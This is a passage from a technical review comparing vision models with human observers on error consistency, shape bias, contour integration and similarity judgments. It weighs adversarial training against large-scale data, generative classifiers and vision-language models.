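| ResNet-50, budget 3 | 1.3 million | 0.530 | 0.239 |
| ResNet-50, budget 5 | 1.3 million | 0.501 | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 1.3 million | 0.559 | 0.208 |
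| ResNet-50, BiT-M | 14 million | 0.654 | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 0.677 | 0.211 |
| ResNet-101, BiT-M | 14 million | 0.672 | 0.252 |
| ResNeXt-101, SWSL | 940 million | 0.698 | 0.237 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.829 | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.708 | 0.281 |
| People | | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The human figures are averages from Wolff and colleagues. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different estimate of the human ceiling, about 0.39. Every model in the table falls well short of both estimates.

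### Adversarial training compared with more data

The first five networks in the table have the same architecture and training images but different $\ell_2$ budgets. Kappa rises with every increase in the budget, although it barely changes between budgets of 3 and 5, where accuracy falls most. In the main text, Geirhos and colleagues stress that these networks lose accuracy on distorted images. The rise in kappa is easy to miss because the exact scores are in an appendix.

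Kappa is higher at budget 5 than at budget 0, even though the network agrees with people about as often. The share of images on which the network and a person are both right or both wrong is 0.654 at budget 0, 0.669 at budget 1 and 0.649 at budget 5. Because the network is right less often at budget 5, chance would predict less agreement, so about the same amount of agreement gives a higher kappa.

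ResNet-50 allows the fairest comparison between adversarial training and more data, because the table includes versions of it trained in several ways. The standard version scores 0.208. Training on 940 million images raises that by only 0.003, while BiT-M training on 14 million raises it to 0.240, the same score as adversarial training on 1.3 million. The two networks trained on more data are far more accurate, at 0.677 and 0.654 compared with 0.501 for the adversarially trained one. The gain from adversarial training depends on the baseline: it is 0.062 over the budget-0 network but only 0.032 over the standard one. The scores are also noisy enough that gaps of a few hundredths between neighbouring networks may not be meaningful.

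More data also doesn't reliably produce more human-like errors. Noisy Student is the most accurate of the 52 models and more accurate than people, but its kappa is below that of the standard ResNet-50. Its high accuracy limits its kappa, but not nearly enough to explain this, because at the average accuracies in the table it could still reach a kappa of about 0.7.

Much of CLIP's lead over the robust networks may come from its higher accuracy. CLIP normally classifies with 80 wordings of each class description. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023), a version of CLIP with a single wording had an accuracy of 0.550, about the same as the robust networks, and a kappa of 0.257, only slightly higher than their 0.240.

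The copying model of Klein and colleagues, which converts kappa into the share of a person's results that a model would have to copy, supports the same conclusion. For a person who is 72% accurate, the network at budget 0 would have to copy about 21% of the results, the network at budget 5 about 30%, and CLIP about 28% with 80 wordings or 30% with one. This calculation is rough because it applies the formula to averages over conditions of very different difficulty. It suggests that the robust networks and CLIP are about equally human-like in which images they misclassify, and that CLIP is also human-like in how many it classifies correctly.

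### When accuracy makes errors more human-like

The average over 17 sets combines two different patterns. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people are more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicts its kappa almost perfectly. Large training sets help a lot on these five. CLIP scores best, followed closely by the SWSL networks, which have a conventional architecture. On the other twelve sets, the best models are more accurate than people, and higher accuracy is not associated with higher kappa.

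This is partly because unequal accuracy limits kappa, and a gain in accuracy brings a model closer to human accuracy on the five sets but can take it further away on the twelve. But each of the five sets also either removes fine surface detail or sets it against the object's outline, so a model has to use the outline to answer correctly, as people do. A photograph with low contrast or altered colours may still contain fine patterns that identify the object to a network but not to a person, so a model can be right for reasons unrelated to human vision.

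Geirhos and colleagues also compared the models with one another. On sketches, most models made very similar errors and formed one large cluster, which included standard, self-supervised and adversarially trained networks and vision transformers. People formed a separate cluster. CLIP and SWSL fell between the two, and some of these data-rich models were the first whose errors were more like people's than like standard models'. Adversarial training raised kappa on average, but on sketches the adversarially trained networks stayed in the large cluster.

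Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same photographs fail on the same images because they learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to predict the label in those photographs. They tested this by changing either the architecture or the training data. On edge drawings, kappa between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a quite different convolutional network, was 0.68. Between two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a repainted version of it, kappa was only 0.10. The difference was smaller on sketches (0.74 and 0.44) and almost disappeared on silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67). The robust ResNet-50s learned from attacked versions of the same ImageNet photographs as the standard networks, which may explain why the two groups share many errors.

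### Generative classifiers

The models discussed so far are all discriminative, meaning they map an image to a label. In 2023, Jaini and colleagues turned three models that generate images from text into classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images.

To classify a picture $x$, the program adds random noise to it and asks the diffusion model to restore it 16 times, once for each category, with prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". The category whose restoration comes closest to the original wins:

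$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}_\theta(x_t, y, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after adding random noise $\varepsilon$ at level $t$, and $\tilde{x}_\theta(x_t, y, t)$ is the restoration that the model with weights $\theta$ produces when the prompt names category $y$. The average is over many random draws, and the weight $w_t = e^{-7t}$ gives lightly noised versions the most influence. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If all categories are equally likely beforehand, the most probable category is the one that makes the picture most probable. The restoration error approximates that probability. The third model, Parti, builds an image piece by piece and can calculate the probability directly.

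Jaini and colleagues compared the three with the 52 models from 2021 and with ViT-22B, Google's 22-billion-parameter vision transformer trained on 4 billion images. Imagen's kappa of 0.309 was the highest any model had reached.

| Model | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, fine-tuned at 224 pixels | 0.84 | 0.20 |
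| ViT-22B, fine-tuned at 384 pixels | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B, fine-tuned at 560 pixels | 0.64 | 0.28 |

On cue-conflict images, the generative classifiers' errors clustered with people's, while the discriminative models' errors resembled one another. The generative models also reproduced some illusions. When asked to restore the drawing that people can see as either a rabbit or a duck, they drew each animal facing the way people see it. But all three generative models were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and one of them, Imagen, did badly on images that keep only fine detail.

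A model's size and training data do little by themselves to determine how closely its errors match people's. The three versions of ViT-22B are the same size and share the same 4 billion training images, but differ in the resolution of their final training. Their kappa ranges from 0.197, below the standard ResNet-50, to 0.281, level with CLIP. The version with the highest kappa is the least accurate of the three.

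Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training teaches a model to ignore fine texture. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with the same kind of noise added, for 300 passes through the data instead of the standard network's 90. Tested without the added noise, its kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the standard network, and its accuracy on distorted images was 0.57, compared with 0.56. Random noise therefore raised kappa as high as the strongest adversarial training did, without reducing accuracy. This is only one network, and it trained for longer than the standard one, so the result is not conclusive, but it weakens the case that human-like errors require worst-case perturbations.

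### The effect of blurring

Imagen also differed from the other models in image size, which went unnoticed at first. Its classifier works on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, while the other models used much larger ones. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail, much as blurring does. Wolff and colleagues tested whether this loss of detail, rather than generative training, explained Imagen's score.

They took OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an open version of CLIP trained on about 2 billion captioned images, and changed only the test images. Its kappa was 0.28 on the original images. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again raised it to 0.35, well above Imagen's. A Gaussian blur with a width of 2.5 pixels gave 0.37, and stronger blur gave lower scores. They also used gradient descent to find the filter that gave the highest kappa. This filter was also mostly a blur and scored 0.38, but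 they fitted and scored it on the same images, so the extra 0.01 may not be real.

Wolff and colleagues attribute the gain to the limits of what people can see in 200 milliseconds. The eye's optics and early visual processing weaken fine detail, more so when an image appears only briefly, but a network receives every pixel at full strength. When the researchers filtered the images to match measured human contrast sensitivity at that duration, kappa was 0.365, almost the same as with the best Gaussian blur.

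Blurring also lowers OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, the same as people's, which makes a higher kappa possible. But this change in overall accuracy probably does not account for the gain. On the copying model, again using averages, the share of human results that OpenCLIP would have to copy rises from about 26% to 37%.

Blurring the test images brought a web-scale model closer to people without any further training, so part of its earlier distance came from detail that people could not use. Adversarial training may work partly in the same way, since Wolff and colleagues cite earlier findings that more robust networks rely more on coarse detail. If robust networks already ignore fine detail, blurring their test images should raise their kappa less than it raises that of ordinary networks. Wolff and colleagues do not plot the effect of blur for adversarially trained networks, so their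 plots cannot test this. Training on blurred images seems to help much less than blurring at test time, as networks trained that way in earlier work stayed well below a kappa of 0.2.

Even if blur explains Imagen's lead, generative training may have some effect of its own. Chang Ortega and colleagues isolated that effect with eleven networks that shared an architecture and a dataset. Each network used one set of weights both to predict an image's label and to estimate how probable the image is. A coefficient $\alpha$ set the balance between the two tasks, from 0 for labels only to 1 for image probability only. Kappa with people was highest at an intermediate $\alpha$. Part of this training resembles adversarial training, because the program repeatedly changes its input along a gradient before it updates the weights. However, it changes the input to make it more probable, while adversarial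 training does so to raise the classification loss.

### Architecture and the strength of distortion

Web-scale models are usually vision transformers, whereas the robust networks on this benchmark are convolutional. If transformers made more human-like errors regardless of training, architecture would explain some of the web-scale models' lead.

Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, compared four vision transformers with a BiT-M ResNet-50, all trained on the same large version of ImageNet. On images with conflicting shape and texture, the transformers had a higher kappa with people. The researchers then compared the distribution of errors, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

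$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\frac{D(p\,\|\,m) + D(q\,\|\,m)}{2}}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

$p$ and $q$ are the two observers' distributions of errors, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. A smaller distance means more similar errors. The transformers were again closer to people when errors were counted only by the object's true category, of which there were 16. The ResNet was closer when errors were counted by both the true category and the wrong answer given, which makes 240 kinds of error. The transformers thus had trouble with the same kinds of object as people, but their wrong answers were less human-like than the ResNet's.

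In a second experiment, Tuli and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on blurred, recoloured, rotated and partly covered images. The ResNet's preference for shape increased, but its kappa with people fell.

In their 2026 study, Xu and colleagues compared the two architectures separately under mild and severe distortion. To put different distortions on one scale, they measured how much each lowers human accuracy:

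$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

The accuracies are on a logit scale, $l = \ln(a/(1-a))$ for an accuracy of $a$, which spreads out values near 100%. $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's averages on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted images. A level of blur can have almost the same $\Delta$ as a loss of coarse detail, even if the images look nothing alike. A statistical clustering method sorted the conditions into four groups, which amount to little or no distortion, mild distortion, severe distortion, and images that people could not recognise at all.

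Xu and colleagues scored each of 31 models by averaging its kappa and misclassification agreement, scaled by the human ceiling. Under mild distortion, image-text models and convolutional networks ranked above vision transformers. Under severe distortion, image-text models and vision transformers ranked about equally, both above convolutional networks, whose kappa fell almost to zero on heavily blurred or noisy images. The introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, apparently by mistake, since the paper's rankings, significance tests and discussion all match the abstract.

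Image-text models were therefore the most consistent group. BLIP, which learned partly from model-written captions, kept an especially stable rank between mild and severe distortion. Architecture still mattered within the group, as versions of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder did better under mild distortion than under severe. But the image-text models were also trained on far more images than the other models, most of which were trained only on ImageNet, so the ranking cannot separate the effect of captions from that of more data.

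People still agreed with one another more than they did with almost any model. The difference was smallest in which wrong labels they chose for mildly distorted images, where several models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another.

### Robust networks beside current models

*HumanVQA* is a newer benchmark in which people and models answer questions about images. Different groups of people view the images under different conditions, such as a brief glimpse or a guided search. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.4 for the best match between a model and a group's majority answer, compared with 0.63 between one participant and the rest under guided search. These scores are not comparable with those on model-vs-human, since the task is different and a majority answer removes many individual slips. But on this task too, models agree with people less than people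 agree with each other.

The model-vs-human scores for adversarial training still come from the five ResNet-50s of 2021. Jaini and colleagues compare them with newer models, and only eight of the 58 entries have a higher kappa than the ResNet-50 trained at budget 5: Imagen, Stable Diffusion, two versions of ViT-22B, two of CLIP and two BiT-M networks. All eight were trained on at least 14 million images. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, the two adversarially trained with the largest budgets have the highest kappa.

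Robust networks thus do very well for the amount of data they use, and web-scale models have the highest scores. Whether a larger robust network would score as high is unknown. Jaini and colleagues added no newer robust networks to the original five, and none of the 31 models that Xu and colleagues ranked is adversarially trained. The comparison is therefore between a ResNet-50 and models up to several hundred times larger.

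## Which models recognise objects by shape, as people do?

Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, which set shape against texture, including one with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, showed that image to a network trained on about a billion photographs. The network's top five guesses were tusker, electric ray, chimpanzee, Indian elephant and hippopotamus. Across the full set of images, people chose the shape in 96% of the cases where they named either the shape or the texture, and Jaini and colleagues found that individual observers ranged from 92% to 99%.

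Adversarial training and larger datasets have both brought networks closer to the human level of shape bias. Adversarial training raises a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to about 70% without any new images. Larger datasets had much less effect at first, but by 2023 the largest vision transformer had reached 87%, and models that generate images scored as high as people.

### Shape bias at each budget

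Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured 48 ResNet-50s that had learned from ImageNet in different ways. Fifteen of them belong to one series with identical settings except for the norm and the budget. These are most of that series:

| Norm | Budget | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0.21 | 75.8% |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.1 | 0.28 | 74.8% |
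| $\ell_2$ | 0.25 | 0.34 | 74.1% |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 0.41 | 73.2% |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 0.48 | 70.4% |
| $\ell_2$ | 3 | 0.65 | 62.8% |
| $\ell_2$ | 5 | 0.69 | 56.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5/255 | 0.37 | 73.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1/255 | 0.45 | 72.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 2/255 | 0.54 | 69.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 0.62 | 63.9% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.5% |

Shape bias rises at every step in the table, and the early steps lower accuracy only slightly. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 nearly doubles shape bias and lowers accuracy by less than three points. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04 to shape bias and lowers accuracy by almost seven points. The choice of norm makes little difference, since budgets that lower accuracy by about the same amount give about the same shape bias.

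A network could also raise its shape bias just by losing the ability to name textures, because the score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) allows a check on this by reporting the share of all cue-conflict images on which a model names the shape, with every other answer counted as wrong. An ordinary ResNet-50 names the shape on 17% of the images and one adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 does so on 44%, so the robust network does recognise more objects by their shape.

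The robust network names the shape on 44% of the images, still far below the 78% for people. Combined with its shape bias of 0.65, this implies that it names the texture on a little under a quarter of the images and something else on about a third. People give such unrelated answers about a fifth of the time.

Gavrikov and colleagues repeated the test on other architectures, including XCiT, a family of vision transformers. The smallest XCiT named the shape on 26% of the images after ordinary training and 47% after adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The largest adversarially trained XCiT, with 104 million parameters, reached 49%. After ordinary training, transformers name the shape somewhat more often than convolutional networks do, but after adversarial training all the architectures score between 42% and 49%.

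The same study reports kappa scores for robust networks larger than the ResNet-50s of 2021. The three robust XCiTs, from smallest to largest, have average kappas with people of 0.241, 0.248 and 0.227 on the model-vs-human benchmark, about the same as a robust ResNet-50. Making a robust network four times larger while training it on the same ImageNet photographs therefore does not make its errors more human-like.

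Gavrikov and colleagues use spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across an image, to explain why resistance to tiny perturbations favours shape. Textures such as fur consist largely of high frequencies, while outlines require low ones. Attacks on ImageNet models mostly alter the high frequencies, so a network that has to withstand them learns to rely on coarse structure.

Measurements by Gavrikov and Keuper fit this account. They removed fine detail from test images and recorded what fraction of its normal accuracy each network kept. The fraction rose from 0.62 without adversarial training to 0.76 with adversarial training at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. But a network can have a high shape bias without ignoring fine detail. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures, whose textures don't predict the label, has a shape bias of 0.81 but keeps 0.56 of its accuracy on the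 coarse images, less than an ordinary network.

### A billion images in 2019

Orhan tested whether a very large training set would have a similar effect. Facebook had released four ResNeXt-101 convolutional networks trained on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels, and then on ImageNet. One had the same architecture as a network trained only on ImageNet, so the two differed only in their training data. The extra images raised shape bias from 25.9% to 39.1%.

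The three larger networks had a shape bias between 40.6% and 42.8%, although the biggest had 829 million parameters. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on 1.3 million images with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 has about the same shape bias. Orhan concluded that more training data alone was unlikely to eliminate the texture bias.

More training data does not always bring even this modest gain in shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on an additional 100 million photographs. It generally recognised objects better than the ordinary ResNet-50, but both had a shape bias of 0.21.

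The Instagram networks show that some shape bias can come from data without any real robustness. One of them, which had not been trained on attacked images, kept a surprising 40.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack, but only 0.3% under a fifty-step attack. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 55.7% to 47.9%. Orhan also searched for images that strongly activate single units in the largest Instagram network, and the results looked almost identical to the starting pictures, as they do for ordinary networks.

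### What changed by 2023

Google's ViT-22B reached a shape bias of 87% in 2023, the highest recorded for any vision model at the time. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained it on about 4 billion images and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet (*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*). The Instagram networks' training also ended with ImageNet, so this final stage does not by itself bring back the texture bias.

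ViT-22B differed from the largest Instagram network in nearly every other way. It had 26 times as many parameters, was trained on four times as many images, and was a transformer rather than a convolutional network. Its labels came from a semi-automatic system with 30,000 classes. According to Jaini and colleagues, ViT-L, a smaller transformer, has a shape bias of 42% after training on 14 million images, as high as the convolutional networks reached with a billion. So the switch to transformers probably explains part of the rise. It is unclear how much of the rest came from data and how much from size, because both grew together.

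The 87% should not be credited to scale alone, because image resolution may also have affected it. Djolonga and colleagues did the main training on images of 224 by 224 pixels, then fine-tuned separate versions at 224, 384 and 560. The 87% belongs to the 384-pixel version. The model cuts every image into patches 14 pixels wide, so each patch spans a sixteenth of the image's width at 224 pixels but only about a twenty-seventh at 384. Each patch therefore covers less of an object at the higher resolution, which could plausibly shift the balance between texture and outline. The three versions also differ widely in kappa and in accuracy on distorted images.

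Jaini and colleagues turned three image generators into classifiers that scored higher still, with Imagen at 99%, Stable Diffusion at 93% and Parti at 92%. All three are smaller than ViT-22B and were trained on less data. Imagen's score may be partly due to the small images it classifies, but small images can't explain the other two scores, because Parti works at 256 pixels and Stable Diffusion at 512. Two image-captioning models trained on 9 billion image-text pairs scored above most ordinary classifiers but below the image generators.

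Training with diffusion-style noise may also increase shape bias. A ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues trained this way had a shape bias of 57%, compared with 21% for the standard one. When they added noise to the test images as well, its shape bias rose to 78%, but its accuracy across the benchmark fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and its errors became less like people's, with kappa falling from 0.24 to 0.18.

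This network also allows a comparison between random and worst-case perturbations. Gavrikov and Keuper measured its shape bias at 51% and its ImageNet accuracy at 67.2%. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 gives 54% and 69.1%. Worst-case perturbations therefore score slightly higher on both measures, but random noise alone seems to produce most of the effect on shape bias. The two studies measured shape biases of 57% and 51% for the same network, so the score can shift by several points with the details of testing.

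### How the question affects the answer

CLIP's shape bias depends heavily on the wording of the class descriptions. Using the same images and network weights, Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 80% with a single wording for each class and 57% with the usual 80 wordings, which make CLIP more accurate. The 23-point gap is about as large as the effect of raising the $\ell_2$ budget from 0.5 to 3.

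Many newer systems join an image encoder such as CLIP's to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave cue-conflict images to a range of these vision-language models. In one test, the model picked the best description from a lettered list of classes. In the other, it wrote a short caption, and a separate program matched the caption to the class closest in meaning. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% in the first test. Among the models that could do both tests, it averaged 61.6% in the first and 63.9% in the second.

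Most of the models scored above the image encoder they usually use, a CLIP model with a shape bias of about 60%, and Gavrikov and colleagues take this as a sign that language changes which visual cues a model uses. Their comparison of eleven models with the exact encoder inside each one gives weaker support. Only four differed significantly from their encoder; two scored higher (by 4.2 and 7.4 points) and two lower (by 3.9 and 9.5). Adding a language model can therefore change shape bias but does not reliably raise it.

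Instructions have a clearer effect. Telling a model to attend to shape or to texture moved its shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in accuracy. Instructions favouring texture often worked better than those favouring shape. These models evidently detect both cues, and the prompt influences which one the answer reflects. An ImageNet classifier has no prompt, so its shape bias is more fixed.

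### Recognising objects from fragments

Recognising an object when most of its outline is missing is harder than preferring an outline to a texture. People can recognise such objects because they join separate pieces of an edge into one contour, an ability called contour integration. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 models.

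The researchers took photographs of 48 everyday objects without backgrounds, extracted the contours, and replaced each contour with separate marks. The marks were either short line segments that followed the direction of the edge or dots, which have no direction. The number of marks varied over nine levels, from 12% to 100% of the maximum that fit without overlapping. Half of the participants saw the segments and half saw the dots. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants chose which of 12 categories the object belonged to. Everyone also saw the full contours and the colour photographs.

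Participants saw the images in order from fewest marks to most, so they might have learned the objects along the way. The researchers checked for this with a control experiment on ten more participants.

Models with ImageNet labels could answer using those labels directly. For every model, the researchers also fitted a simple linear classifier to its second-to-last layer, using 120 other fragmented pictures. People got no such practice with fragmented pictures.

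The models still did much worse than people. With the fewest marks, people and the models with fitted classifiers were about equally poor. But in the curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted, each doubling of the number of marks added about 20 percentage points to people's accuracy and only about 6 to the models'. Without the fitted classifier, the models gained about 3 points per doubling. People reached 50% accuracy with 35% of the marks. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, was the exception and came close to human accuracy without a fitted classifier.

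Training set size correlated with accuracy at r = 0.814, which corresponds to about two thirds of the variation between models. The computation a model spends on each image correlated at only 0.334, and architecture mattered less than either in a joint analysis. Models began to approach human accuracy only when trained on around 5 billion images.

The correlation is strong, but it probably overstates what more data would do for a model that already has a lot. The researchers trained about half of the models themselves, some on only a few hundred images, and such a wide range of dataset sizes makes a strong correlation easier to find. Models with huge training sets also tend to be larger and newer, which may explain part of the correlation.

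People recognised objects drawn in segments much more accurately than objects drawn in dots, which suggests that they use the direction of each piece to join it to the next. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference the integration bias. On average it was smaller in models than in people, and it grew with the size of a model's training set (r = 0.594). Among the fifty models also tested on corrupted photographs, those with a larger integration bias did better (r = 0.671). Neuroscientists have usually attributed contour integration, the joining of pieces into an outline, to connections between neighbouring cells in the first visual area of the brain. These models have no such connections, so a system can apparently learn something similar from data.

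Lonnqvist and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of its pictures. The networks became better at recognising fragments and slightly worse at recognising colour photographs. They also had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures to increase that bias. The researchers conclude that contour integration leads to shape bias. However, a network trained on the photographs and versions made only of dots also gained a high shape bias. Dots have no direction to integrate, so the shape bias may come simply from training on pictures without texture.

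It is still unclear how adversarial training affects performance on fragments. The main analysis groups the models by training data, computation and architecture, but does not compare robust networks with ordinary ones, so its strong result for scale is not evidence against adversarial training.

### Doubts about the measure

Gavrikov and Keuper's results from 48 ResNet-50s give little support to the idea that networks relying on shape cope better with unfamiliar images, a hope that partly prompted early research on shape bias. The only regular pattern across all 48 was that networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The best modern training recipe reached 80.3% accuracy with a shape bias of only 0.17.

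The adversarially trained networks followed a separate pattern, in which accuracy on cartoons, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects rose from 35.8% without adversarial training to 41.0% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255, then fell to 34.8% at 8/255. Accuracy was highest at a moderate shape bias of around 0.5. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that these networks share nearly all their settings, so the pattern may not hold for adversarial training in general.

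This criticism is about whether shape bias is useful, and a trait can be human-like without being useful. It also applies more strongly to adversarial training than to scale. All 48 networks were trained only on ImageNet, where a strong shape bias came with lower accuracy. ViT-22B has a shape bias of 87% and reaches 89.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a simple classifier trained on its features, so a model with enough data can combine a strong shape bias with high accuracy.

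The textures in the test images may also be harder to make out than the shapes. If so, the human figure of 96% partly reflects that difficulty, and any observer that reads texture poorly will look shape-biased. That would weaken the human benchmark for both routes. Robust networks have learned to ignore fine detail, and Imagen never receives it, so their high scores may reflect an inability to use texture more than a preference for shape. Large vision-language models can usually report the texture when asked, so for them the greater worry is that the score changes with the prompt.

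Cue-conflict images may also fail to test whether a model uses the whole shape. A model could answer "cat" from a pair of pointed ears alone. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures has a high shape bias, yet Lonnqvist and colleagues found that its integration bias was barely half that of people.

Robust networks show a similar weakness on pictures that contain only shape. Gavrikov and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on silhouettes from 48% to 61%, compared with 75% for people. Its accuracy on edge drawings rose only from 24% to 26%, or three more drawings out of 160, while people recognised 87%. The smallest XCiT's accuracy on edge drawings fell from 38% to 32%. Adversarial training makes a network classify images by shape much more often when shape and texture conflict, but it does little to help the network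 recognise line drawings.

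## Which models judge similarity as people do?

When people judge how similar two images are, they may be judging semantic or perceptual similarity. Semantic similarity is about which objects belong together, so a dog goes with a dolphin rather than a submarine. Perceptual similarity is about how close two images look, such as whether a blurred or a noisy copy of a photograph looks more like the original. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that the middle layers of small networks match perceptual judgments best, while the final layers match semantic judgments best, so a model that matches one kind of judgment may not match the other.

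Networks trained on large and varied datasets match people's judgments of semantic similarity most closely, although their lead is small until researchers reweight the networks' features. Highly accurate ImageNet classifiers match judgments of perceptual similarity less well than moderately accurate ones do. Almost no semantic comparisons include adversarially trained networks, so there is no direct test of whether scale and diverse data match adversarial training on semantic similarity.

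### How a network picks the odd one out

The main evidence on semantic similarity is the 1.46 million odd-one-out answers for THINGS images. The odd-one-out task avoids a problem with rating scales, where one person's "7 out of 10" may be another's 5. A network's choice is computed from the cosine similarities between its representations of the images, so it depends on how much weight each feature has in those representations.

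Suppose a network described each picture with only two numbers, one for how animal-like the object is and one for how much blue surrounds it. A dolphin gets (2, 3), a submarine (0, 3) and a dog (3, 0). The similarities are then:

$$\cos(\text{dolphin},\text{submarine}) = \frac{2\cdot 0 + 3\cdot 3}{\sqrt{13}\cdot 3} = 0.83, \qquad \cos(\text{dolphin},\text{dog}) = \frac{2\cdot 3 + 3\cdot 0}{\sqrt{13}\cdot 3} = 0.55$$

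The submarine and the dog have a similarity of 0. The dolphin and the submarine are the closest pair, so the network's odd one out is the dog, whereas most people would presumably pick the submarine. But the network already contains the information to pick the submarine, since its first number separates the animals from the vehicle. If we double that number, the dolphin becomes (4, 3) and the dog becomes (6, 0). The similarity of dolphin and dog then rises to 0.8 and that of dolphin and submarine falls to 0.6, which makes the submarine the odd one out.

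Muttenthaler and colleagues made this kind of correction systematically with a linear probe, a matrix $W$ that reweights and mixes the numbers in a representation. For a triplet of images $i$, $j$ and $k$, the probability that a person sees $a$ and $b$ as the closest pair is modelled as:

$$p(\{a,b\}) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab})}{\exp(S_{ij})+\exp(S_{ik})+\exp(S_{jk})}, \qquad S_{ij} = (Wx_i)\cdot(Wx_j)$$

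Training the probe finds the $W$ that makes the human answers most probable, with a penalty on large weights. The researchers fitted the probe on one set of objects and tested it on others, so it could not score well just by memorising which objects people pair. A network's score without the probe reflects its own arrangement of objects, while its score with the probe shows how much of the human arrangement a simple reweighting can recover.

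### Accuracy and size barely matter

The 2022 study covered about 70 networks. These are the scores of the web-scale models and two ordinary classifiers, where guessing gives 33.3% and the human ceiling is 67.2%:

| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy | With linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 56.5% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 1.3 million | 76.1% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
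| CLIP, ResNet-50 encoder | 400 million, captioned | 73.3% | 52.8% | 56.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 encoder | 400 million, captioned | 76.1% | 51.4% | 57.7% |
| ALIGN | over a billion, captioned | 85.1% | 43.6% | 58.1% |
| BASIC-L | 6.6 billion, captioned | 89.5% | 50.7% | 57.4% |
| ViT-G/14 | 3 billion, labelled | 89.0% | 53.9% | 57.7% |

Without the probe, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, matches people's choices as often as BASIC-L, an image-text model that is 33 points more accurate on ImageNet. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099 without the probe and 0.222 with it.

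ImageNet accuracy is a useful guide to how well a model finds the odd image out when the answer depends on category, but not when it depends on which images people find alike. The researchers built a second set of triplets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, by taking two images from one broad category and one from another. On these triplets, ImageNet accuracy predicted success very well.

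Architecture had little effect either, at least among convolutional networks. Sixteen networks of different designs, trained with the same objective, ranged from 71.7% to 80.8% on ImageNet but only from 50.4% to 51.7% on the triplets. The number of parameters was unrelated to their triplet score. This controlled comparison included no vision transformers. The transformers trained only on ImageNet scored much lower on the triplets, between 37% and 43%, but their training also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to architecture.

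The training objective made a large difference to odd-one-out accuracy. Among ResNet-50s that all reached 77% to 78% on ImageNet, the lowest score was 41.0%, for a network trained to minimise squared error, and the highest was 52.8%, for one trained with a "cosine softmax". Cosine softmax classifies an image by the angle between its representation and a vector for each class. The odd-one-out test also compares angles, so this similarity between training and test may explain some of the network's lead. But it was still six points ahead of the squared-error network with the probe.

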